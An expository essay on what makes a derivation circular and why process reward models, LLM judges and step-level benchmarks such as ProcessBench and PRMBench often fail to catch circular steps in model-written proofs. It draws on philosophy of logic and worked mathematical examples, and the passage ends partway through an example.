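# Detecting circular reasoning in derivations written by language models

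## What makes a derivation circular, and when is that a fault?

A derivation is a sequence of written steps meant to establish a conclusion. Proofs are derivations, and so are students' worked solutions to algebra or physics problems. The writer starts from givens, which are statements that need no proof in that derivation, such as the conditions of the problem, the axioms of the theory, or results that everyone involved already accepts. Each step relies on premises, which may be givens or the results of other steps. A derivation is circular when the writer assumes the conclusion or supports a step with a premise that depends on the conclusion.

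Large language models (LLMs) now write many derivations, and people often use other models, called critics, to point out or score the errors in them. Some critics are process reward models (PRMs), which developers train to score each step of a derivation. Others are LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade the derivation as a whole. Before asking whether critics detect circular reasoning, we need to know what makes a derivation circular. We also need to know why circularity is an error, which is less obvious than it looks.

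### Begging the question, support cycles and redundant loops

To beg the question is to use the conclusion, or a statement equivalent to it, as a premise without proving it independently. (In everyday English the phrase often means "to raise the question", which is something else.) For example:

> After every prime number there is a larger prime number.
> So there are infinitely many primes.

The premise is true and the conclusion follows from it, but anyone who wanted a proof of the conclusion will want a proof of the premise just as much.

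A support cycle is a chain of statements, each resting on the next, that returns to its start with no independent support. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that a certain triangle ABC has two equal sides, and the solution runs:

> AB = AC, because the angles at B and C are equal.
> The angles at B and C are equal, because AB = AC.

Each "because" appeals to a theorem of Euclid, so a critic that checks one line at a time may well pass both. The circle is a fault here because the two claims have "no independent support". If the problem had stated that the two angles are equal, the first line would be a complete proof and the second a harmless extra. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, describes a similar case, in which people vouch for one another in a circle and an outsider also vouches for one of them. The chain is circular but does not seem to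 beg the question.

A circular derivation, then, is one that begs the question or contains a support cycle on which its conclusion depends. A redundant loop is a different matter:

> From x + 2 = 5 it follows that x = 3.
> Doubling gives 2x = 6, and halving gives x = 3.

The second line returns to x = 3, which the first line had already properly derived. The extra steps are unnecessary, but the derivation is still sound. Papers on language models often call both redundant loops and circular derivations "circular logic", although only circular derivations fail to prove their conclusions.

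The philosopher Walton names two faulty patterns: "equivalency" circularity, where a premise restates the conclusion, and "dependency" circularity, where the support for a premise relies on the conclusion. But Lander University's *Petitio Principii* notes that most current textbooks use "begging the question", "circular reasoning" and *petitio principii* interchangeably.

### Why logic alone does not condemn a circle

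An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so "P, therefore P" is valid. *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) combines this with the standard definition of a fallacy, an argument that seems valid but is not, and concludes that "P, therefore P" is circular and valid but not fallacious. This result is awkward because nobody would accept the argument as a proof of P.

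Adding a rule to the definition that no premise may repeat the conclusion would still miss some circular arguments. Take "Either 97 is prime or 2 = 3; but 2 is not 3; so 97 is prime." If the writer's only ground for the first premise is that 97 is prime, the argument is circular, although the conclusion appears in the premises only as one half of an "or". The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan held something close to this rule. He thought every genuine case of begging the question reduces to one in which the conclusion is identical to a premise or to one part of a premise joined by "and". Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, reply that many clearly circular arguments have the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P".

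Treating all circularity as a fault also risks condemning good arguments. John Stuart Mill argued that all valid arguments beg the question, because nobody can be sure that all men are mortal without already being sure that Socrates is mortal. Edwards (1998), in *Pathological Circularity*, accepts a mild version of this claim, that all good arguments are weakly circular, and concludes that the fault cannot be circularity as such.

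Charles Hamblin, the Australian philosopher whose book *Fallacies* (1970) revived the subject, offered a way out by distinguishing three sets of criteria for a good argument, which are summarized in course notes at McMaster University. The truth-based criteria require that the premises be true and that the conclusion follow from them. The epistemic criteria are stricter and require that the arguer know the premises to be true and that the conclusion be in doubt without the argument. The dialectical criteria require that the parties to a discussion accept the premises but not accept the conclusion without the argument. "P, therefore P" meets the truth-based criteria whenever P is true, but it fails the other two sets because the same statement can't be both known and in doubt, or both accepted and not accepted. A step-by-step check is a truth-based test, since it checks only whether each step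 is true or follows from its premises.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* classes begging the question as an epistemic fault, not a logical one. Most philosophers who write on the subject would agree that a circular argument in some way fails to prove its conclusion, but they disagree about what it means to prove something.

### Where the fault lies

Aristotle held that people know first principles through themselves and everything else through something prior and more certain. In *Prior Analytics*, he therefore defines begging the question as trying to prove by means of itself something that is not self-evident. A person can do this directly, by assuming the point at issue, or indirectly, by proving A through B and B through C when the natural proof of C goes through A. For Aristotle, someone who uses a premise as uncertain as the conclusion also demonstrates nothing,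 but begs the question only if the terms involved are identical or interchangeable.

Adding steps to a circular derivation does not remove the fault. In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle argues against people who held that every truth can be demonstrated because demonstrations may run in a circle. He replies that premises must be prior to the conclusion and better known than it, and that the same thing cannot be both prior and posterior to another. He adds that someone who shows that B follows from A and A from B has shown only that if A is, A must be, which is "a simple way of proving anything".

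Walton points out that the idea of axioms as self-evident truths is now widely discredited. Aristotle's account may still work for mathematics, because mathematicians stipulate their axioms and then ask which theorems they can prove before others. But they can usually prove the same theorems in several orders, so there is no single "natural" order as Aristotle thought.

Hamblin preferred to explain the fault as a breach of the rules of a discussion. In one of Hamblin's formal dialogues, two players, White and Black, each keep a list of the statements they are committed to, and two rules prevent circles. A player may ask "Why S?" only if the other player is committed to S and the asker is not. The other player must then either withdraw their commitment to S or answer with statements that both players are already committed to. Suppose White asks why A, and Black answers "B, and B implies A".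 That answer is allowed only if White is already committed to B, so White cannot go on to ask why B, and Black cannot complete the circle by answering "because A".

Woods and Walton showed that players can argue in a circle without breaking these rules, because the dialogue lets them withdraw commitments. Suppose both players start by accepting B and accepting that A and B imply each other. White asks why A is true, Black cites B, and White concedes A. White then withdraws B and asks for reasons to believe it. Black cites A, which White has just conceded, and White accepts B again. The players have now used B to support A and A to support B. To rule this out, their analysis suggests that an argument should count as non-circular only if its conclusion is established later than its premises. This is Aristotle's requirement of priority, understood as the order of stages in an inquiry.

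In later work, Walton describes an argument's "probative function" as giving someone who doubts the conclusion a reason to accept it. An argument can do this only if the doubter can accept the premises independently of the conclusion. In the standard example, a bank manager asks Smith, a loan applicant, for a credit reference. Smith names Jones, and when the manager asks how to know that Jones is trustworthy, Smith vouches for him. The manager doubted Smith to begin with, so this assurance provides no new reason to trust Smith.

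The epistemic accounts concern reasons for belief, and Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, divides them further into objective and subjective. On the objective account, which John Biro developed, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises except on the basis of the conclusion. The subjective account comes from David Sanford and from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Begging the question* (1999). On Sinnott-Armstrong's criterion, as Ritola reports it, an argument begs the question if a person's belief in the premise depends on their belief in the conclusion or on their reason for believing it.

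The difference shows in a short argument: "Jones is a man who has never married; therefore Jones is a bachelor." Someone argues in a circle if they decided from Jones's looks that Jones was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, forgot where that idea came from, and now offer it as evidence. Someone who has read the municipal registers can offer the same two sentences as a good argument. The objective account does not distinguish these cases, since the propositions are the same. The bank example is also a problem for it, because one could find out about Jones without first trusting Smith.

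Ritola nevertheless defends the objective account, using a case that is a problem for the subjective one. Suppose we knew that the world is either God's, in which clear perception is trustworthy, or a demon's, in which it is not. Then "I clearly perceive that there is a God; therefore there is a God" begs the question. Two philosophers who believe neither statement can see that it does, but the subjective account can't explain this by pointing to a fault in their beliefs. Ritola concludes that both accounts should be kept. Sgaravatti, in *Petitio Principii*, makes circularity relative to a body of evidence. An argument is circular if a person with that evidence could justifiably believe the premises only by also justifiably believing the conclusion. McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, doubts that circular arguments involve a mistake in reasoning. Nobody can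 come to believe something on the basis of already believing it, so on this view a circular argument fails to display any inference that could be mistaken.

This dispute matters less for written derivations than it might seem, because a critic has only the text and the problem. The critic cannot see how the writer arrived at a premise, and when the writer is a language model, it is unclear what that history would be. The subjective account is therefore of little use to a critic, and the useful test is objective, namely whether the premise can be derived from the givens without using the conclusion. The dialogue accounts are still partly relevant, though, because what a writer may take as given depends on who set the problem and for whom.

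### Four forms in mathematics

An argument can be circular because its premise restates the conclusion in different words. In the classic example, which is not mathematical, the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately imagined someone arguing that unbounded freedom of speech is advantageous to the State because it is highly conducive to the interests of the community that individuals should enjoy perfect liberty of expression. Walton observes that a diagram of this argument shows two separate statements and no circle, so the analyst has to recognise that they mean the same thing. Lander University questions even this equivalence, because "the State" and "the community" may not be the same thing.

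In mathematics the rewording is often a change of logical form. Someone who must prove that n is even whenever n² is even may write, "because if n were odd, n² would be odd." That sentence is equivalent to the claim. If the writer goes on to prove it, by noting that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, the result is the usual proof, and it is fine. If the writer leaves it unproved, in a setting where the claim itself needs proof, the derivation begs the question. Replacing a goal with an equivalent one is ordinary good practice, provided the writer proves the replacement. "Equivalent" can't simply mean that each statement implies the other given the axioms, because that holds of any two theorems of the same theory. A grader has to judge whether the premise is so close to the conclusion that it needs the same proof, and graders will sometimes disagree.

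A derivation can be circular because it uses a lemma (an auxiliary result) whose usual proof needs the theorem being proved. For example, students often prove that (sin x)/x tends to 1 as x tends to 0 by L'Hôpital's rule, which lets them replace the numerator and denominator with their derivatives to get (cos x)/1, which tends to 1. The calculation is correct, but it uses the lemma that the derivative of sine is cosine. At x = 0, that derivative is by definition the limit of (sin h)/h, which is the limit the students are trying to find. The derivation is therefore circular in a course that defines sine with triangles and circles, where the usual proof of the lemma relies on this limit. It is sound if the course defines sine by an infinite series, because one can then prove the lemma by differentiating the series. The written derivation is the same in both courses, so a reader can't tell from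 it alone whether it is circular.

A derivation can be circular because it assumes that the object it is meant to construct exists. Aristotle gave the example of people who think they are constructing parallel lines but rely on facts they could not prove unless parallels existed. A modern example involves the sequence that starts with √2 and in which each further term is √(2 + the previous term). To prove that it converges to 2, a student writes, "Let L be the limit. Then L = √(2 + L), so L² − L − 2 = 0, and since L is not negative, L = 2." The answer is right, but the student also had to prove that a limit exists, and the first sentence assumes it. The same method applied to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where each term is twice the one before, gives L = 2L and hence L = 0, even though the terms grow without bound. The student can repair the proof by showing separately that the first sequence increases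 and never exceeds 2, which guarantees a limit.

*A proof written backwards from its goal.* The inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means states that, for any two numbers a and b that are not negative, (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab). A common attempt at a proof goes like this:

1. (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab)
2. a + b ≥ 2√(ab)
3. (a + b)² ≥ 4ab
4. a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0
5. (a − b)² ≥ 0, which is true because no square is negative.

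If each line follows from the one above, the argument starts from its own goal and ends at a true statement. This doesn't show that the goal is true, because false statements also have true consequences. For example, squaring both sides of 1 = −1 gives 1 = 1. But every step here is reversible. Adding 4ab to both sides of line 5 gives line 3, taking square roots gives line 2 (which is legitimate because a + b is not negative), and halving gives the inequality. The lines in the opposite order are therefore a proof. The original order also works if the writer states that each line is equivalent to the next and the equivalences hold.

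Reversibility does need checking. With a = b = −1, line 5 is true (0 ≥ 0) and so is line 3 (4 ≥ 4), but line 2 is false, since −2 is less than 2. Only the step from line 3 up to line 2 requires a and b to be nonnegative, and this requirement is easy to miss when the proof is written backward.

It is debatable whether an unrepaired backward proof is strictly circular. If line 1 is a premise, the derivation begs the question. If the writer means to infer line 1 from the truth of line 5, the error is arguing from a consequence back to its source. Aristotle lists establishing "the antecedent by means of its consequents" as a failure distinct from begging the question. Two competent graders could therefore reject the same proof but classify the error differently.

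### Sound patterns that look circular

Proof by mathematical induction is not circular, though it worries many beginners because its central step seems to assume the result. To prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every positive whole number n, the writer checks n = 1, then assumes the formula for some number k and derives it for k + 1 by adding k + 1 to k(k + 1)/2, which gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. This step assumes the formula only for the single number k. The case n = 4 rests on n = 3, which rests on n = 2, which rests on n = 1, which the writer checked directly. The proof would be circular if the writer assumed the formula for all k, or used the case k + 1 in deriving the case k + 1.

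Proof by contradiction also starts from an unproved assumption, but that assumption is the opposite of the conclusion. To show that √2 is irrational, the writer supposes that it equals a fraction p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even and can be written as 2r. It follows that q² = 2r², so q is even too, which contradicts the supposition that the fraction was in lowest terms. The supposition is therefore false, and the conclusion does not depend on it. The argument "Suppose √2 is rational. But √2 is irrational. Contradiction." has the same outward form, but it is circular because its second sentence assumes the conclusion.

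A ring of implications is the pattern that most resembles a support cycle. For a whole number n, consider the statements "n is even", "n² is divisible by 4" and "n² is even". A standard, concise way to prove them equivalent is to show that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first. Arrows drawn for these implications form a circle, but the proof is valid because it shows only how the statements are related, not that any of them is true. For n = 3, all three are false and the implications still hold.

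Lander University gives a pair of arguments whose circularity is a fault. The first is that if people have free will, they are morally responsible, and people have free will, so they are morally responsible. The second is that if people are morally responsible, they have free will, and people are morally responsible, so they have free will. The two "if" statements form a circle, but they could both be true. The fault is that the claim that people have free will and the claim that they are morally responsible are each supported only by the other.

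## Why can every step pass inspection when the whole is circular?

Each of the two free-will arguments is valid, so a reader who checks them separately finds nothing wrong. Most people still check proofs one step at a time, and this usually works. A short proposition shows the assumption that this method depends on.

### When checking each step is enough

Take a derivation with finitely many steps, each of which draws one statement from some premises. Suppose that:

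1. the conclusion of each step follows from its premises;
2. every premise is either a given or the conclusion of some step;
3. the dependencies contain no cycle, so that a reader who starts at any step and keeps moving back to a step that supplied one of its premises never meets the same step twice.

Then the conclusion of the whole derivation follows from the givens.

To prove this, we start at any step and keep moving back as condition 3 describes. No step comes up twice and there are only finitely many, so we must eventually stop. By condition 2, we can stop only at a step whose premises are all givens, and by condition 1, that step's conclusion follows from the givens. We then set the step aside, add its conclusion to the givens, and repeat the argument until no steps remain. Whatever follows from consequences of the givens also follows from the givens, so every conclusion, including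 the last, follows from the original givens.

A step-by-step check tests only condition 1. Here is what can happen without condition 3:

> 2 = 3, because 4 = 6.
> 4 = 6, because 2 = 3.

Halving both sides of 4 = 6 gives 2 = 3, and doubling both sides of 2 = 3 gives 4 = 6. Both steps therefore follow from their premises, and each premise is the conclusion of the other step, yet the result is false. A critic could still catch this pair by noticing that 4 is not 6. That won't work here:

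> √2 is irrational, because √2 + 1 is irrational.
> √2 + 1 is irrational, because √2 is irrational.

Adding or subtracting 1 never turns an irrational number into a rational one, so both steps are valid, and this time both statements are true. A critic that checks every statement for truth and every step for validity will pass both lines. But the two lines give no more reason to believe that √2 is irrational than the other pair gives to believe that 2 = 3.

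Condition 3 is stricter than it needs to be, because a redundant loop also breaks it. In the earlier example that goes from x = 3 to 2x = 6 and back, the statements depend on one another in a cycle, but deleting the last step leaves a derivation that meets all three conditions. Condition 3 need only require that a reader can pick one supporting step for each statement the conclusion needs, without the chosen steps forming a cycle. The lines about √2 fail even this weaker requirement.

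Most writers follow a rule that would seem to exclude circles altogether, namely that a step may cite only givens and earlier steps. If we number the steps, every move back to a supporting step then leads to a lower number, so nobody can return to where they started. A writer who keeps to this rule has to begin the √2 argument somewhere:

> 1. √2 + 1 is irrational.
> 2. So √2 is irrational.
> 3. So √2 + 1 is irrational.

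There is no cycle now, but line 1 has no support, so condition 2 fails instead. The same happens to any circle, because its earliest step needs a premise that only a later step could supply. At that point, the premise is neither a given nor established.

A critic that also tested condition 2 would therefore catch every circle in a derivation written in this order. But in ordinary prose, an unsupported premise looks just like a given. Mathematicians often write "since √2 is irrational" without proving it, and readers accept it. When a reader does object, the fault looks like an ordinary gap rather than a circle. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language, to find the earliest failing step in 4,264 incorrect proofs by Claude models. The most common error was the "unjustified assumption", which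 they define as a claim asserted without support from the preceding steps. Some of these claims may have been taken from the conclusion, but the category also includes claims the model just didn't prove.

### The limit of (sin x)/x, line by line

The earlier proof by l'Hôpital's rule that (sin x)/x tends to 1 is a good test case, because nothing in it is false. Written out in full, it runs:

> 1. As x tends to 0, both sin x and x tend to 0.
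> 2. By l'Hôpital's rule, (sin x)/x has the same limit as the ratio of the two derivatives, provided that ratio has a limit.
> 3. The derivative of sin x is cos x, and the derivative of x is 1.
> 4. (cos x)/1 tends to cos 0, which is 1.
> 5. So (sin x)/x tends to 1.

Bulut (2018), in *Recitation Notes for Nov. 23rd*, written for a calculus course at the University of British Columbia, set students the exercise of explaining why they shouldn't argue this way. The trouble lies behind line 3. By definition, the derivative of sine at x is the limit, as h tends to 0, of

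(sin(x + h) − sin x)/h = sin x · (cos h − 1)/h + cos x · (sin h)/h.

To get cos x from this, we need (cos h − 1)/h to tend to 0 and (sin h)/h to tend to 1. The second limit is line 5 with h in place of x.

Suppose we know that (sin h)/h has some limit L but not what it is. Since (cos h − 1)/h equals −(sin h)/h · (sin h)/(1 + cos h), it tends to −L · 0/2 = 0, and the derivative of sine comes out as L cos x. Line 4 then gives L cos 0 = L, and line 5 becomes "(sin x)/x tends to L". So the argument only gives back the limit we assumed. If we measure angles in degrees, for instance, L is π/180, or about 0.017, and l'Hôpital's rule gives π/180.

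The circularity disappears if the course defines sine by its power series, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, because differentiating this term by term gives the series for cosine, 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − …, without using the limit. Bulut accepts that the rule is "perfectly valid" for anyone who can find the derivative in another way, but adds that the same ideas would then give the limit directly. With the series, dividing by x leaves 1 − x²/3! + …, which tends to 1, so L'Hôpital's rule is unnecessary, though the proof that uses it is still valid. In *Is it really circular to prove the sinx/x limit with L'Hopital?*, a discussion on Physics Forums, some participants call the proof circular and others reply that defining sine by series or integrals avoids the problem, and each side is right for the definition it uses.

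Even the standard geometric proof of the limit of (sin θ)/θ may be circular. Siadat (2017) complains in *Area Inside the Circle* that calculus books still use circular reasoning to prove the formula for the area of a circle. The slides for Siadat's talk *Area Inside a Circle* give the steps. The books find the area by integrating √(1 − x²) with a trigonometric substitution, which needs the derivative of sine, which in turn needs the limit of (sin θ)/θ. To prove that limit, the books bound the area of a sector of the unit circle, but the usual formula for the area of a sector comes from the area of the circle. A student who looked up each fact separately would find an acceptable proof of every one. An instructor can avoid the circularity by defining the size of an angle as twice the area of its sector in the unit circle, instead of by arc length, because the sector formula then holds by definition.

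A critic may not know which of these facts the writer can take as given. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for finding errors in worked solutions, gives critics a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, and asks for the number of the earliest paragraph with an error. The prompt doesn't list the results the solver may use. A critic given the sine derivation with such a prompt may be right to pass line 3, since a student in any later course can use the derivative of sine freely. To reject the line, the critic would have to guess that the problem comes from the opening weeks of calculus.

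### Three ways to miss the circle

A critic can pass a circular step because it checks whether the step is true, not whether the earlier steps support it. When a problem begins "prove that", the statement to be proved is nearly always true, so a premise that assumes this statement will be true too and will contradict nothing the critic knows. Asking whether the step "follows" may not help either. Every theorem follows logically from the axioms, so a critic that already knows the theorem can always say that it follows. Readers want each step to be small enough that they can see why it follows, and how small that is depends on the reader.

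Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discuss a proof on which critics disagreed. The problem concerns 1,985 numbers with only small prime factors, and step 5 claims that one can take out a certain number of matching pairs. Lean rejected the formal version of the step, and the researchers judge that the written argument does not justify the count. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only at step 6. This is weak evidence because the claim about pairs is true and step 5 sketches a proof of it, so the dispute is partly about how much detail a proof needs. The proof is also not circular. A clearer example from the same researchers is a proof about a sum of quadratics, which derives an inequality, introduces a symbol at step 19 and stops without producing the two zeros required by the theorem. All four commercial models accepted all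 nineteen steps. As in a circular proof, the fault lies in the whole argument, so someone checking for false statements would not find one.

The steps that form a circle can be far apart. A standard PRM scores each step from the problem and the text up to that step, according to the formal definition in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a writer uses Lemma 2 at step 3, promises to prove it later, and proves it at step 12 with the help of step 3. The PRM has no access to step 12 when it scores step 3. When it scores step 12, it has to connect a result that now looks established with a promise made nine steps earlier. An LLM judge has access to step 12 when it checks step 3, but it still has to make the connection. In the sine example, half of the circle is in the textbook rather than the derivation, so rereading the derivation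 would not reveal it.

A derivation can assume its conclusion in different words. To prove that sin x / x tends to 1 as x tends to 0, a student who has learned to avoid l'Hôpital's rule might write: "For small x, sin x equals x plus an error that shrinks faster than x. Dividing by x, we get 1 plus something that tends to 0." The first sentence is the conclusion multiplied through by x. It is also the small-angle approximation, a familiar textbook fact in physics, so a critic that checks for repeated or false statements will find neither.

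These failures need different remedies. Giving a critic the full text does not help if it checks only whether each step is true, and giving it a list of permitted results helps little if it can't recognise the conclusion when it is reworded.

### How training labels treat an assumed answer

What a PRM learns to accept depends on the labels in its training data. Early labels came from people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which produced the widely used PRM800K dataset of about 800,000 labelled steps, annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify; a positive step also makes progress towards the solution; anything else is negative. This scheme suits redundant loops well, because a step that returns to an established result is correct but makes no progress, and so is neutral. (Zheng and colleagues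 lost that distinction when they trained their own PRM on the data, since they counted neutral steps as positive.)

Circular steps are harder to classify. An annotator could reject one as inappropriate in context, but the definitions do not require annotators to trace where a premise gets its support. The annotators also had the correct final answer, though no reference solution. The answer was meant to clear up their own misunderstandings, but it may also have made a premise that assumes it look unobjectionable. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the earliest "significant error", a step where the reasoning is incorrect or which puts the correct solution out of reach unless someone revises the step. A step that assumes the right answer can count as an error only on the first ground, because the correct answer remains within reach.

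Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularised a cheaper kind, known as Monte Carlo labels. The paper defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate this, a language model completes the solution from that step N times, with N = 8 in the paper's experiments. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the known right answer. The "hard" label is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this definition introduces some noise, but found the labels good enough to train a useful process reward model (PRM).

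The definition is about the future of a solution, not about the support for a step, and this matters for circular reasoning. Suppose the problem is to find how many diagonals a 12-sided polygon has, and the solution runs:

> A 12-sided polygon has 54 diagonals, each with two ends, so each of the 12 corners is an end of 2 × 54/12 = 9 diagonals.
> The polygon therefore has 12 × 9/2 = 54 diagonals.

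Both lines are true, but the derivation is circular. An honest solver would have obtained the 9 by noting that a corner has no diagonal to itself or to its two neighbours. In a hypothetical test, a model finishes the solution eight times from each of several opening steps. With no opening step, it gets the right answer in four of eight attempts.

| Opening step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Score after step ÷ score before |
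|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 9 diagonals at each corner, with the reason | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Circular: 54 diagonals, so 9 at each corner | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False: 10 diagonals at each corner | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |

The sound step leaves the model some work, and the model twice fails to halve 108. After the circular step, the answer is already written down and the model only has to repeat it, so the circular step gets the highest soft label of the three. These counts are invented, and the result is inferred from how the labels work, not from an experiment.

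The closest experimental evidence concerns solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Experts who checked solutions with correct answers for Zheng and colleagues found an error in 3.5% of those for the grade-school problems of GSM8K and in 51.8% of those for the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs on these cases in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Averaged over four sets of problems, a model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the wrong step in 3.8% of the cases, while the same base model trained on the human labels of PRM800K located it in 38.2%. The cases include errors of every kind and the two training sets differ in more than their labels, so the figures do not isolate circular reasoning. But they fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation that Monte Carlo labels train a model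 to predict future success instead of judging the present step.

Xie and colleagues later measured this noise by comparing hard Monte Carlo labels with human ones. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. One cause is that a capable model often corrects a wrong step and still reaches the right answer, so the wrong step is labeled correct. To reduce such errors, they had an LLM judge look for continuations that explicitly revise the step, and counted those as failures. This raised agreement for all seven models, to 71% at best. It would probably do little to catch a step that assumes the answer, though, because the assumed answer is correct and no continuation needs to revise it.

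Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, also found many incorrect steps with Monte Carlo scores above zero. They divide the score after a step by the score before it, and accept the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. On the invented numbers in the table, this rule correctly rejects the false step, which the hard label had accepted, but it gives the circular step the highest ratio. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the ratio outside mathematics, to steps in writing software tests, with a plain cut-off of 0.5 for the opening step. An opening step that gave away the answer would clear that cut-off easily.

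Another common remedy is to check the labels against a second source. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and an LLM judge agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data. A PRM of the same size, trained on a larger set filtered this way, reached 53.9% on the cases with right answers and wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues used a similar filter and discarded about 51% of their candidates. *SCAN* (2025) observes that training on the verdicts of critic models essentially transfers the error-detection ability of large models to smaller ones. If so, the smaller models presumably also miss the errors that the large ones miss, and a filter of this kind will remove circular steps only when the judge already recognises them.

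Reliable step labels are still hard to produce by machine. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on "pseudo labels" did very badly at locating errors, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for that task. The Lean labels of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues are a promising alternative, because a formal step that uses an unproved claim normally fails even if the claim is true. But these labels are noisy too. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of them sound.

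### Looking for the first wrong step

In most of this work, the annotator or critic names only the earliest wrong step. ProcessBench, the best-known example, has 3,400 solutions, and for each one a critic must return the number of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose this format because the status of later steps is debatable. If a solver finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does valid algebra with the 2, it is hard to say whether those steps are right or wrong.

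Marking the first wrong step is sensible for a slip in arithmetic, but a circular argument may not have an obvious one. The solution from the previous section proves two sides of a triangle equal from two equal angles, and the angles equal from the sides. One annotator may mark the opening line because nothing supports its premise. Another may accept that line provisionally, expecting a proof about the angles to follow, and mark the next line because it relies on the sides being equal. Both have understood what is wrong. The backward proof of the inequality of means raises the same problem, since one can object to either its first line or its final inference.

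This kind of disagreement can affect what ends up in a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues assigned each solution to three experts and, if needed, brought in up to two more until three agreed on the same answer. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Agreement was harder to reach on faulty solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the original three experts agreed on 47.8% of those with an error and 80.1% of those without. If every expert rejected a circular solution but no three named the same step, it would be discarded, just like a solution that nobody understood. It is unknown whether this removed many circular solutions, and it would be hard to find out from the labels because the annotators did not have to record the type of error.

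In principle, the fault in a derivation whose steps cite only what comes before is the earliest premise that is neither given nor established. ProcessBench lists "unwarranted assumptions" among its errors, which works well for a solution that begs the question in a single line. But under its guidelines, a gap in the justification is an error only if it makes the solution invalid, and people can reasonably disagree about whether assuming something true does that. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead mark the earliest unjustified step even if it is true. They believe this difference mostly explains why their verifier trailed one trained on PRM800K by 8.1 points on ProcessBench, despite beating it on four other benchmarks. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the behaviour of a related verifier, which flagged a step earlier than the reference answer 158, 236 and then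 379 times over three successive checkpoints.

The format also affects what PRMs learn. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that effective training requires only the first wrong step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses a binary search to find that step efficiently. A model continues the solution from its midpoint, and if any continuation reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second. If the solver assumed the right answer in the first half, the search will almost certainly miss that error.

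Developers often discard the steps after the first labelled error. Zhang and colleagues dropped every step after that point, and in the second phase of *Let's Verify Step by Step* the annotators stopped labelling there. Suppose a solution assumes a claim at step 2 and, at step 9, "proves" it from the conclusion. If step 2 is labelled as the error, the PRM never trains on step 9, where the reasoning becomes circular. If step 9 is labelled instead, step 2 enters the training data as a correct step. An annotator who saw the problem would want to record both steps and the connection between them, but the format only allows one step number.

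## What does the "circular logic" category in step-level benchmarks measure?

A benchmark can show how critics handle circular reasoning only if it labels the type of error, not just the first wrong step. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels error types, and one of its nine categories is "circular logic". Several developers of newer PRMs report their results on it. The category's definition describes a redundant loop, but the one example printed in the paper begs the question.

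### How the cases came about

PRMBench contains 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps. To make them, Song and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K in which every step is correct, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to work a particular type of error into each one. GPT-4o returned the altered solution, a list of the flawed steps and a short explanation. (One category works differently. It contains only correct solutions, and tests whether critics accept several routes to the same answer.)

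Song and colleagues then discarded outputs in the wrong format. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the cases and judged that over 92% of the alterations were reasonable and of the intended type, and that over 98% really changed the solution. These rates cover all categories together, so the rates for circular logic alone could be higher or lower.

The circular-logic category has 758 cases. They average 10.3 steps, of which 2.8 are flawed.

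The nine categories fall into three groups. "Soundness" covers false or contradictory steps, "sensitivity" covers missing conditions and traps, and "simplicity" covers unnecessary steps. Circular logic is in the simplicity group, along with redundancy. If A → B is a correct inference, Song and colleagues write a redundant version as A → C → B and a circular one as A → C → A → B. They list circular logic separately only because it is common. They also say the loop creates "an infinite cycle", although in their formula the reasoning leaves the loop and reaches B.

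### Three solutions to one equation

Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 2 = 11. A clean solution takes two lines:

> Subtracting 2 from both sides gives 3x = 9.
> Dividing by 3 gives x = 3.

Here is a solution with a redundant loop:

> Subtracting 2 from both sides gives 3x = 9.
> Doubling gives 6x = 18.
> Halving gives 3x = 9.
> Dividing by 3 gives x = 3.

This fits the formula A → C → A → B exactly, with 3x = 9 as A. The two middle lines are a waste of time, but they are true and the solution is sound. A solver can also go wrong like this:

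> Let x = 3.
> Then 3x = 9, so 3x + 2 = 11, as the problem requires.
> Therefore x = 3.

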